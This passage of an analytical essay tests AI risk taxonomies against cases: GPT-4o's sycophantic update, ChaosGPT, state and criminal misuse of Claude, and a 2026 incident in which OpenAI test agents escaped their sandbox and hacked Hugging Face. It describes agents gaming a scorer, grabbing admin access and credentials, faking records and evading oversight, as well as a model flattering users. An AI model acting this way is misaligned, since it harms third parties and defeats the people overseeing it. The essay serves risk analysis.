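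Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. Raising that share to 40% makes the flattering answer win by 7.2 to 6.8.

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What OpenAI learned |
|---|---|
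| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good |
| A trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the update |
| Safety tests that could block a release | These mostly concerned harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers said that the model "felt" slightly off |
| A release test for sycophancy | None existed |

Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of its release process. The company therefore had to weigh good test results against the testers' vague unease. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

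OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers. The makers of the fictional advice bot could not have withdrawn it so easily, because people had downloaded copies.

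### Distress, lawsuits and what courts have decided

OpenAI did not estimate in either account how many people the update had harmed. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a rare harm could have affected many people.

Six months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated how many of its users showed signs of distress in a given week. About 0.07% showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Out of 500 million users, these shares would be 350,000, 750,000 and 750,000 people, with some people in more than one group.

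The estimates do not establish that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Any population of that size includes many people in distress, and OpenAI made no comparison with people who don't use chatbots. Rare conditions are also hard to count: if one person in 10,000 has a condition and a test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, it will flag about ten healthy people for each one who is ill. By October, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5, so the estimates are weak evidence about the effects of the April update.

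The lawsuits against OpenAI also cover much more than those few days. In its *Case Update*, the Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represent some of the plaintiffs, says the coordinated California cases arise from GPT-4o as a product. One suit alleges that a young woman, Alice Carrier, expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times between January 2024 and her death in July 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. The blog post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while and that the April update made this much worse.

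The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as his "suicide coach". According to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*, OpenAI called his death a tragedy but denied responsibility, saying that he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and had broken the terms of use.

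Focal News reported in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) that the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco included 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states present sycophancy as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and make them dependent.

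These remain allegations. Courts have ruled on how the cases will proceed, not on who was at fault. In April 2026, a federal judge decided that two lawsuits over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed himself, and his mother, whom he had killed, could continue side by side, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths. On 1 December, KQED still treated OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

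A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. Under strict product liability, a maker can be liable for a defect even without proof that it was careless. If that rule applied, the company's expectations would matter less in law than they do in TASRA.

### Expected impact and expected risk

Nobody has established that the April update caused harm on the scale TASRA requires. An analyst can still treat it as a near miss and classify it as if OpenAI had left the update running and the harm had spread.

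OpenAI is clearly a unified creator. Whether it expected a major impact depends on what counts as the technology, a difficulty the flash crash also raised. OpenAI expected "a fairly subtle update" and did not announce it in advance, so the case is Type 2, like the advice bot, if the technology is the update. If the technology is ChatGPT, with its 500 million weekly users, OpenAI surely expected a major impact and the case is not Type 2.

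The second reading is better, because the update could have done widespread harm only through a service that so many people already used. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, concluding that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI expected a substantial risk. Its staff had discussed sycophancy, and some testers had doubts about this model, but finding its tone slightly off is not the same as predicting that it would encourage people's delusions. On OpenAI's own evidence, the release fits Type 3 best.

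Some of the lawsuits over GPT-4o allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week in May 2024 to launch the model a day before a Google event. The state complaints also cite whistleblowers as evidence that the company should have known about dangers in its products. If courts accepted these claims, the harm from GPT-4o as a whole might belong in Type 4, "willful indifference", even if the April update stayed in Type 3.

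### How knowledge changes the type

Critch and Russell's story about X-corp is a clearer case of Type 4. X-corp uses A/B testing, giving different versions of a product to different users and keeping the version that does better. Its employees complain that the company has no adequate way to check whether this process benefits users, but X-corp keeps expanding and harming people after the failed audit. Critch and Russell write that employees who detect a danger may find it very hard to change a profitable strategy unless outsiders might expose the company or intervene.

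Like X-corp, OpenAI ran an A/B test and let users' approval outweigh the doubts of its own staff. But OpenAI's testers had only a vague impression, whereas X-corp's employees had identified a specific failing. Once it had reason to worry, OpenAI also acted differently from X-corp, reversing its decision within days. Public complaints may have been part of the reason, since OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up in its first account of the reversal.

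The timing matters because a creator's expectations can change while its software stays the same. By the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that the update was behaving badly. If it had left the update running to keep users happy, the harm from Monday onwards would have been Type 4, even though OpenAI had released the same model believing that it would benefit users. The story of the email assistant stops at a similar point, when its creators have just realised what it does to people. The harm remains an unwelcome surprise if they now change how they train the assistant, but if they leave it alone because it is popular, they are acting as X-corp did.

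In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. In automated tests on difficult conversations that suggested such reliance, the new version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. Such scores are not exact, since clinicians who judged responses on mental health topics agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. But if a later model did badly on these tests and OpenAI released it anyway, the company could hardly describe the resulting harm as worse than expected.

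TASRA does not specify at what point an analyst should ask what the creators expected. It would be more precise to classify each decision separately, such as releasing a model, leaving it in use, or training the next one the same way. One product could then appear under several types, but a regulator could see when the company had learned enough to be obliged to act.

### The mechanism without the people, and the reverse

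The overview by Hendrycks and colleagues explains the mechanism better than TASRA's tree. Its rogue-AI chapter treats systems that pursue users' engagement as a case of proxy gaming, and a thumbs-up is a similarly imperfect proxy for whether an answer helped someone. The updated GPT-4o was a small instance of a rogue AI in the same limited sense as the boat in the racing game. Its training had favoured something other than people's interests, but OpenAI could still withdraw it.

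This diagnosis suggests the technical remedy of rewarding something closer to what people need. OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. That should help, but satisfaction is also only a proxy for what people need. Users of the email assistant, for example, felt supported for years while it made them distrustful.

The rogue-AI chapter does not classify cases by who knew what, so it would not separate the email assistant from X-corp's product. The overview's category of organizational risks, however, can cover OpenAI's decision to release the update despite its testers' doubts.

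The evaluation proposal by Shevlane and colleagues is a poorer fit. It lists persuasion as a dangerous capability, but persuasion means changing what people believe, and a sycophantic model mostly confirms what they already believe. A test of whether a model can talk someone into saying a particular word would not detect sycophancy. The proposal's second question is about a model's propensities, which could include flattery, but it concerns only extreme harm. Even if every allegation in the lawsuits were true, the known cases would be far below that level.

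There is a good argument for leaving such cases out. Tests for extreme risks need scarce experts, and a developer that had to test for every harmful chatbot behavior might test for biological weapons less thoroughly. Society also has other ways to deal with faulty products. In this case, users complained, the company withdrew the update within days, and courts can decide whether it owes anyone compensation for wider harm from GPT-4o. People can learn from a mistake of this size and try again, which may be impossible after a catastrophe.

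This argument justifies a narrow scope for the evaluation proposal only if people notice the harm early and can reverse it. Critch and Russell describe a version of the email story in which neither condition holds. Neighbouring governments use AI software to negotiate laws and treaties, and the software learns to keep officials engaged. It settles their short-term disputes while making the agreements more and more complicated, until the governments depend on it for foreign affairs. Trade slowly declines and wars become more frequent. The software would learn this behaviour from the same kind of feedback that made GPT-4o sycophantic, so a developer that treats flattery only as a flaw in a consumer product might overlook it in a system that advises governments.

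## Harm ordered by people: ChaosGPT and an AI-run espionage campaign

OpenAI did not want GPT-4o to encourage anyone's delusions. In other cases, a person gives an AI agent a harmful goal and the agent pursues it as well as it can. Responsibility may still be complicated even though somebody meant harm, because the person who gives the order usually doesn't work for the company that made the model. The three schemes differ on whether that person or the company matters.

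### An agent told to destroy humanity

In early April 2023, somebody posted a video of ChaosGPT, a modified version of Auto-GPT. Auto-GPT, an open-source program released days earlier, used a language model to split a goal into small tasks and work through them with tools such as web search. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), the user told ChaosGPT to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality", and set it to run until it had finished.

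ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapons and found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It also started a second agent to help with the research, but that agent said it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive the agent, failed, and went back to searching by itself. When Vice reported on ChaosGPT, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

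Hendrycks and colleagues say ChaosGPT failed because it could not make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. All three are among the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues had listed a month earlier. ChaosGPT was harmless only because it lacked the ability to achieve its extremely harmful goals.

ChaosGPT's failure is weak evidence about other models. Hendrycks and colleagues imply that it ran on GPT-4, but The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes it as running on the older GPT-3.5. If that is right, the failure doesn't show what GPT-4 would have done with the same orders, let alone what the models of 2026 would do.

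### Malicious, rogue or joking

The overview calls ChaosGPT a rogue AI in its chapter on malicious use, but ChaosGPT meets only half of the definition because its user could close the program. A more capable successor would still belong under malicious use as long as its user could steer it.

Bengio's wider definition excludes ChaosGPT, which couldn't do catastrophic harm, but it would include an autonomous agent able to carry out the same orders. He worries about such agents partly because almost anyone could give them a terrible goal in ordinary language. Building a nuclear bomb, by contrast, takes huge amounts of money and expertise, and a single bomb destroys only a city or region.

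The label "malicious" also fits some of the overview's examples poorly. In the passage on ChaosGPT, Hendrycks and colleagues include people who might set AI agents free because they have grown fond of a chatbot and think it deserves rights. Such a person would release the agent deliberately but without meaning to hurt anybody. TASRA distinguishes this case from terrorism by the person's intent.

TASRA also classifies ChaosGPT oddly, because the type of harm depends on whether its creator was joking. The Decoder called the project "macabre or entertaining", depending on one's point of view, and the creator may well have been joking. If so, and if the creator expected nothing much to happen, a disaster caused by a later version with the same instructions would be Type 2, "bigger than expected", like a laboratory leak. If the creator was serious, the same disaster would be Type 5, criminal weaponization.

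A court would treat a reckless prank differently from attempted mass murder. This distinction is much less useful to a company deciding whether its model should accept such an order. The company can't know whether the user is joking, and an agent able to carry out the order would be just as dangerous either way.

### The campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a serious campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic says with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It investigated for ten days, banning accounts and notifying affected organizations as it went, and published its findings on 13 November.

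The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, so the group misled the model about the work's purpose.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes, which is about 5% of the total working time if we take the middle of each range. But people kept most of the control. They chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, and decided which data to take.

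Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about the claims

Many security experts were unconvinced. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card called the disclosure "a marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other organizations check whether the same attackers had breached their systems. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* said Anthropic also gave no hint of how it had identified the group.

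Others doubted that Claude could have done so much. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get these models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that researchers had found AI agents unable to complete multi-step tasks without human help. In their experience, agents were not much better at automating attacks than decades-old tools.

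Some of this is compatible with Anthropic's account, which includes regular human decisions, common open-source tools and a low success rate. But Anthropic at first got the speed of the attack badly wrong, giving it as thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

The missing evidence is a more serious problem, because outsiders could not check who was responsible. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking, but a government would probably say this whether or not it was involved. A company's confidence in evidence it hasn't shared doesn't settle much either.

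### Whose intention counts?

The TASRA tree begins with harm to a whole society, and GTG-1002 did far less damage than that. It can still be treated as a small example of state use of AI, and it shows a problem with the wording of the tree's questions, which are all about the AI's creators.

Read literally, the tree classifies the campaign by what Anthropic intended and expected. Anthropic is a unified creator that expected Claude to have a major impact and didn't intend the break-ins, so the type depends on whether it expected a substantial risk. When it disclosed the campaign, Anthropic said its evaluations had shown models' cyber capabilities doubling in six months and it had predicted further growth. This points to Type 4, "willful indifference". If Anthropic had judged that its safeguards kept the risk low, the case would be Type 3, "worse than expected".

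Neither answer mentions the spies. "Indifference" also describes Anthropic poorly, because the company asked in the same post why it should keep releasing models that people can misuse in this way. It answered that the same abilities are crucial for defence.

Other passages in TASRA suggest that the type depends on the spies instead. For example, TASRA puts the repurposed delivery drone under Type 5, although its makers are innocent. Critch and Russell also write that barriers against criminal misuse could stop weaponization by states without strong AI laboratories of their own, and such a state would presumably be using somebody else's technology. Even the diagram doesn't match the description of Type 6, since its last question is whether the AI's creators are state actors, while the description is about AI "deployed by states".

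On this reading, GTG-1002 is Type 6 if Anthropic identified the group correctly. It fits better than the case of the fraudster who only types requests into a company's model, because the spies built their own automated attack system around Claude. Espionage is still an awkward case, since the description of Type 6 mentions only war, civil war and law enforcement. But stealing an organization's secrets surely counts as intending to harm someone.

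Critch and Russell expected technical barriers to help against states without strong AI laboratories. For more capable states, they suggested tools for negotiating peace and sharing control of AI. China has strong laboratories, so if the attribution is right, they drew the line between the two groups in the wrong place. A capable state may still prefer a foreign company's product, and then that company's safeguards matter too.

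### One run for each party

An analyst could go through the tree once for Anthropic and once for the spies instead of choosing between them. The first run, with Claude as the technology, gives Type 3 or 4, and the second, with the spies' attack system as the technology, gives Type 6. Critch and Russell come close to this idea when they discuss Type 3 and describe a game with at least four players (the AI system, its creators, its users and the rest of society), but their tree has questions about only one of the four.

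Separate runs would also keep such cases out of Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility", where they would fall if Anthropic and the spies both counted as creators. That label would be plainly wrong for a campaign with a clear chain of command.

The drawback is that an event no longer has a single type, although each party's part in it still does. The analyst also needs a rule for which parties to include. The makers of the open-source tools contributed to the campaign, and perhaps victims with weak security did too. A workable rule might be to include only those who built the AI system, adapted it or gave it orders, because the tree is about harm from AI.

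Even this rule can produce a long list. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) mentions a criminal with only basic coding skills who used AI to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and then sold it. Anthropic made the model, the criminal made the ransomware, and the buyers would carry out any attacks.

Users can also become creators by using one model's output to improve another. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to improve Alibaba's models. If the accusation is true and one of those models later does harm, Alibaba is that model's creator, though some of the model's ability came from Claude.

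Hendrycks and colleagues already treat the parties separately when they discuss remedies. Although their chapter is about malicious users, it proposes making the developers of general-purpose AI legally liable, because developers have more control over their systems and are often better placed to reduce the risk. They suggest strict liability as one option, but at a minimum they want companies held responsible for harm that better development, testing or standards could have prevented. For GTG-1002, a court applying that minimum would have to ask whether Anthropic could have detected the operators sooner.

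### Spies and extortionists in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes a better-documented state case. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used Claude to spy on more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole software for a military drone's vision system and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

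Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise. Microsoft had also investigated some of the same activity. It reported in August that hackers linked to Midnight Blizzard were responsible and that AI had helped with a significant part of their operations (The Insider, *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine*). The two companies' conclusions are not fully independent, since Anthropic cites Microsoft's work, but the evidence is much stronger than for GTG-1002. It also makes it easier to believe that AI agents can do much of a spy's work, although it can't confirm the 80–90%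 estimate from 2025.

Criminals also used Anthropic's models in the same period. The company suspects several of them were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, the thieves took more than a terabyte of data and put it on a public website to press the victim for a ransom.

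With a separate run of the tree for the people who gave the orders, the four cases come out as follows:

| Case | Type for those who gave the orders | Public evidence about who they were |
|---|---|---|
| A successful version of ChaosGPT (imaginary) | 5 if serious, 2 if joking | A video and two tweets from the original |
| GTG-1002 | 6 | Anthropic's assessment, without the underlying evidence |
| GTG-20006 | 6 | Anthropic's assessment and indicators, and Microsoft's investigation |
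| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | 5 | Anthropic's assessment, and the ransom demands |

Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so these aren't typical. In a separate analysis, it counted 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That isn't a count of criminals or attacks, since one person may hold several accounts, and it leaves out anyone Anthropic didn't notice.

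### The same ability in anyone's hands

The extreme-risk evaluation proposal does not require deciding whose intention counts, because it assumes misuse or misalignment from the start. A model that can break into well-protected systems needs strong safeguards whether the danger comes from a spy, an extortionist, a prankster or an agent that attacks without being told to.

GTG-1002 supports this approach. The operators got past Claude's training to refuse harmful work, as the proposal assumes somebody will. If the campaign turned out to be the work of criminals rather than the Chinese state, its TASRA type would change from 6 to 5, but Anthropic would still need the same safeguards. After the campaign, Anthropic improved its automated detection of cyber misuse, which can help against any attacker.

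Testing only the newest and most capable model is not enough, however. All the cyber misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found none on its Fable and Mythos models, and says safeguards greatly limit the harmful cyber work those models will do. Attackers may use whichever model is capable enough and easier to misuse. None of these cases came near the proposal's standard for extreme harm, so they don't refute its focus on frontier models. But they are a reason to retest older models as attackers find better ways to use them.

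The tests also need to cover what a model can do as part of a larger system. Anthropic concluded from GTG-1002 that cyber capability increasingly comes from combining ordinary tools. Most of the attackers' own programming connected those tools to Claude. Testing the model by itself could therefore underestimate what a well-organized user can do with it.

### Finding out who acted

Safeguards on a model don't punish the people who misuse it. To prosecute someone or impose sanctions, a government has to know which person, group or state was responsible. Deterrence also depends on attackers expecting to be identified. A capability test can't help identify them, because its result is the same whoever uses the model.

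The standard of evidence should depend on the response. Banning an account does little damage if the company misidentifies its owner, since the account was still being used for break-ins. Sanctioning a state for what criminals did could cause a serious dispute and leave the criminals free. Anthropic's confidence was enough to justify the bans of September 2025, but a government would need stronger evidence before acting against China.

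TASRA is better suited to these decisions because its last question separates states from everyone else. AI is making that question harder to answer. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-funded state. Anthropic now says sophistication is no longer a reliable signal, because individuals can run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Its 2026 cases include a lone French-speaking hacktivist who attacked several political parties, media organizations and think tanks. Martin also describes a Chinese-speaking group that found previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of its members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, but an investigator judging only by the skill of the work might easily have taken the group for a state team.

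Account records don't always show who was using the system, either. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies check customers' identities before giving them access to dangerous capabilities. But the hacktivist used stolen access keys, and one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks. In such cases, the customer on record is the victim of the theft.

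Investigators still have other evidence, such as the choice of targets. A group that repeatedly targets Ukrainian officials and drone makers is more likely to be working for Russia than for itself. The company that runs the model can also see what its users asked for, which is how Anthropic found these groups. If a group used a downloaded model, no company would have such records. When a company does have them, outsiders learn of them only if it publishes them. David Agranovich, a former US National Security Council official who now works on security at Google, warned that companies will stop sharing such findings unless governments reward or require sharing.

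## Agents that acted outside their tests: the break-ins of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. Nobody had ordered them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet.

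From what Hugging Face could see, spies or extortionists could equally have carried out the attack. Only OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, which showed that no person had chosen the target. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reported what they had learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

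### Two months of warnings

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI switches off some safeguards for such tests to find out the most a model can do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a server inside OpenAI.

Agents had been misusing this server since May. On 12 May, during a training run, one of them needed a file it couldn't get, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through the server, and a team at OpenAI noticed around then.

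On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the server, and staff then discovered that agents had given themselves administrator access to it. OpenAI took the server offline, replaced it with a more restricted one, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered.

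Replacing the server erased the agents' messages but left the agents unchanged. OpenAI had trained some of them during the weeks the first message board existed, and by 8 July they had found a new way to leave each other notes.

### The attack of July

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned each other work, set up mailboxes, and began signing important messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another.

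On 10 July, an agent found and shared Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online. The next day, agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems. About 700 took part, including over 90% of the 533 agents that Wijk and colleagues counted as active on the board at the time.

The agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. The harm to customers seems to have been small. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to this kind of test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

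Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, when an alert about its own systems led it to investigate. It linked the activity to Hugging Face a day later.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale with safeguards that the test left out. Neither model can have held OpenAI's Critical designation for cybersecurity at the time, because the company first gave that designation in September, to Astra.

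### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree somewhat about the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as a search for solutions that the agents could copy. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program would decide whether they had passed.

The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons given by a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. But 97 showed some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records, so most were interested in both. The investigators did not check this sorting closely. The results support their conclusion only weakly, but suggest that OpenAI's version leaves something out.

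The agents cared about the scorer because they already had a way to cheat. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. Hundreds of them helped break into another company partly to get around this check. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

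Impossible tasks seem to have started much of this. No model had produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700 (0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700). ExploitGym's creators estimated that a larger share of the tasks, 30–40%, were impossible. The difference may be because OpenAI didn't check how agents got their flags, so some of the "correct" answers may have come from shortcuts.

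The agents' reasoning shows that some of them knew they were doing something wrong, although early press coverage suggested otherwise. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been completing a task and might not even have considered it cheating. But one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and a third kept using stolen access but decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Such hesitation was rare and seldom changed what the agents did.

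The outside investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential details. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and worried that its summaries were too charitable. If so, the agents may have behaved worse than the investigators describe, and are unlikely to have behaved much better.

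### Is a better score a goal against our interests?

The overview's definition of a rogue AI requires a goal against our interests, and a high score on a test doesn't sound like one. OpenAI had trained the models to seek high scores. Fortune reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told readers that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One could say that the goal was innocent and only the methods were bad, as with a student who breaks into an examiner's office.

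However, this reading would leave the category almost empty. The systems in the standard examples of rogue AI also have harmless goals, such as fetching coffee or fixing the climate. They are dangerous because they keep pursuing those goals when doing so conflicts with what people need. Most of the agents on the message board did the same, even though their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw.

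Their goal also conflicted directly with OpenAI's. The company ran the test to learn what its models could do, and a false pass would have misled it. Unusually, the error would have made the model look more dangerous at that task than it was, but a developer that uses such results to choose its safeguards needs them neither to overstate nor to understate the danger.

Not all the agents were working for their own scores. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the others learn something about the scorer. One wrote, "We should obey collective." They volunteered partly because many of them thought they could no longer pass. But agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators saw little sign of any agent taking advantage of the rest. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official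 tool, and it believes this habit carried over to the improvised one.

The group therefore developed a project of its own, fooling the scorer for everybody, which no person had assigned. This is close to Hammond and colleagues' emergent agency and to the group form of goal drift in the overview, whose other three mechanisms also fit:

- **Proxy gaming:** the agents pursued the score instead of the skill it was meant to measure.
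- **Power-seeking:** 66 of the 100 sampled agents showed an interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure.
- **Deception:** about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them apparently small trials, and the agents wanted to use the technique to fool the automated scorer.

This category describes the behaviour in the attack better than any category in the other two schemes. None of TASRA's questions concerns what a system pursues. The evaluation proposal's check for collusion might have revealed the tendency but would not explain it.

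### Control that nobody was using

The definition also requires that people cannot steer or stop the system, and people did stop these agents. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI ended the active ExploitGym tests soon after it began investigating the alert of 19 July. By 23 July it had shut down all work with that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model.

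During the attack itself, though, the ability to stop the agents was of little use, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop. It was also of little use on 27 June, when staff saw the agents misusing the server but let the test continue.

Shutting down one set of agents did not always undo their work. On 19 July, agents that ran on a different internal model and had not taken part in the earlier break-in found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the server. OpenAI eventually had to remove the server from this research environment.

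The attack is therefore a small instance of a rogue AI, though it fits the term much better than the boat in the racing game does, because these agents left their intended environment, worked unnoticed for days and harmed a third party. Bengio's wider definition of a potentially rogue AI probably doesn't apply, because nothing in the attack suggests that the agents could have harmed a large fraction of humanity.

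A later episode casts some doubt on the second half of the definition. On 20 September, an agent in a training run escaped its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's report on California's complaint against OpenAI, the company detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until people intervened. If that is correct, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing an escape but still relied on people to end it.

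### A company's culture or a model's behaviour

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and called that problem misalignment.

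In the overview's terms, Bonta puts the attack mainly under organizational risks and partly under the AI race, while OpenAI puts it under rogue AIs. Each has an obvious reason, since a state can sue a company but not a model, and a company would rather blame a scientific problem that its competitors haven't solved either than its own carelessness.

Good evidence supports Bonta's classification. Many agents shared one server and one set of credentials. OpenAI gave them tasks that nobody had solved and enough time to look for other ways to pass. Staff dealt with the June and July alerts one at a time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the company's own report as an admission that it missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

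Even the agents' tendency to get around restrictions had an organizational cause. OpenAI later reviewed its training runs and found cases where training had rewarded an agent after it got around a restriction. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the software and received full credit. Probing for ways around restrictions became more common over one of the runs that produced the main model.

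But the two explanations are compatible. Either a carelessly shared server or agents determined to cheat would have done little harm alone. A company that accepted only Bonta's explanation might improve containment while its models got better at escaping. One that accepted only OpenAI's might wait for better alignment research while its staff kept dismissing alerts. OpenAI's plan addresses both, with work on containment, monitoring, training and incident handling.

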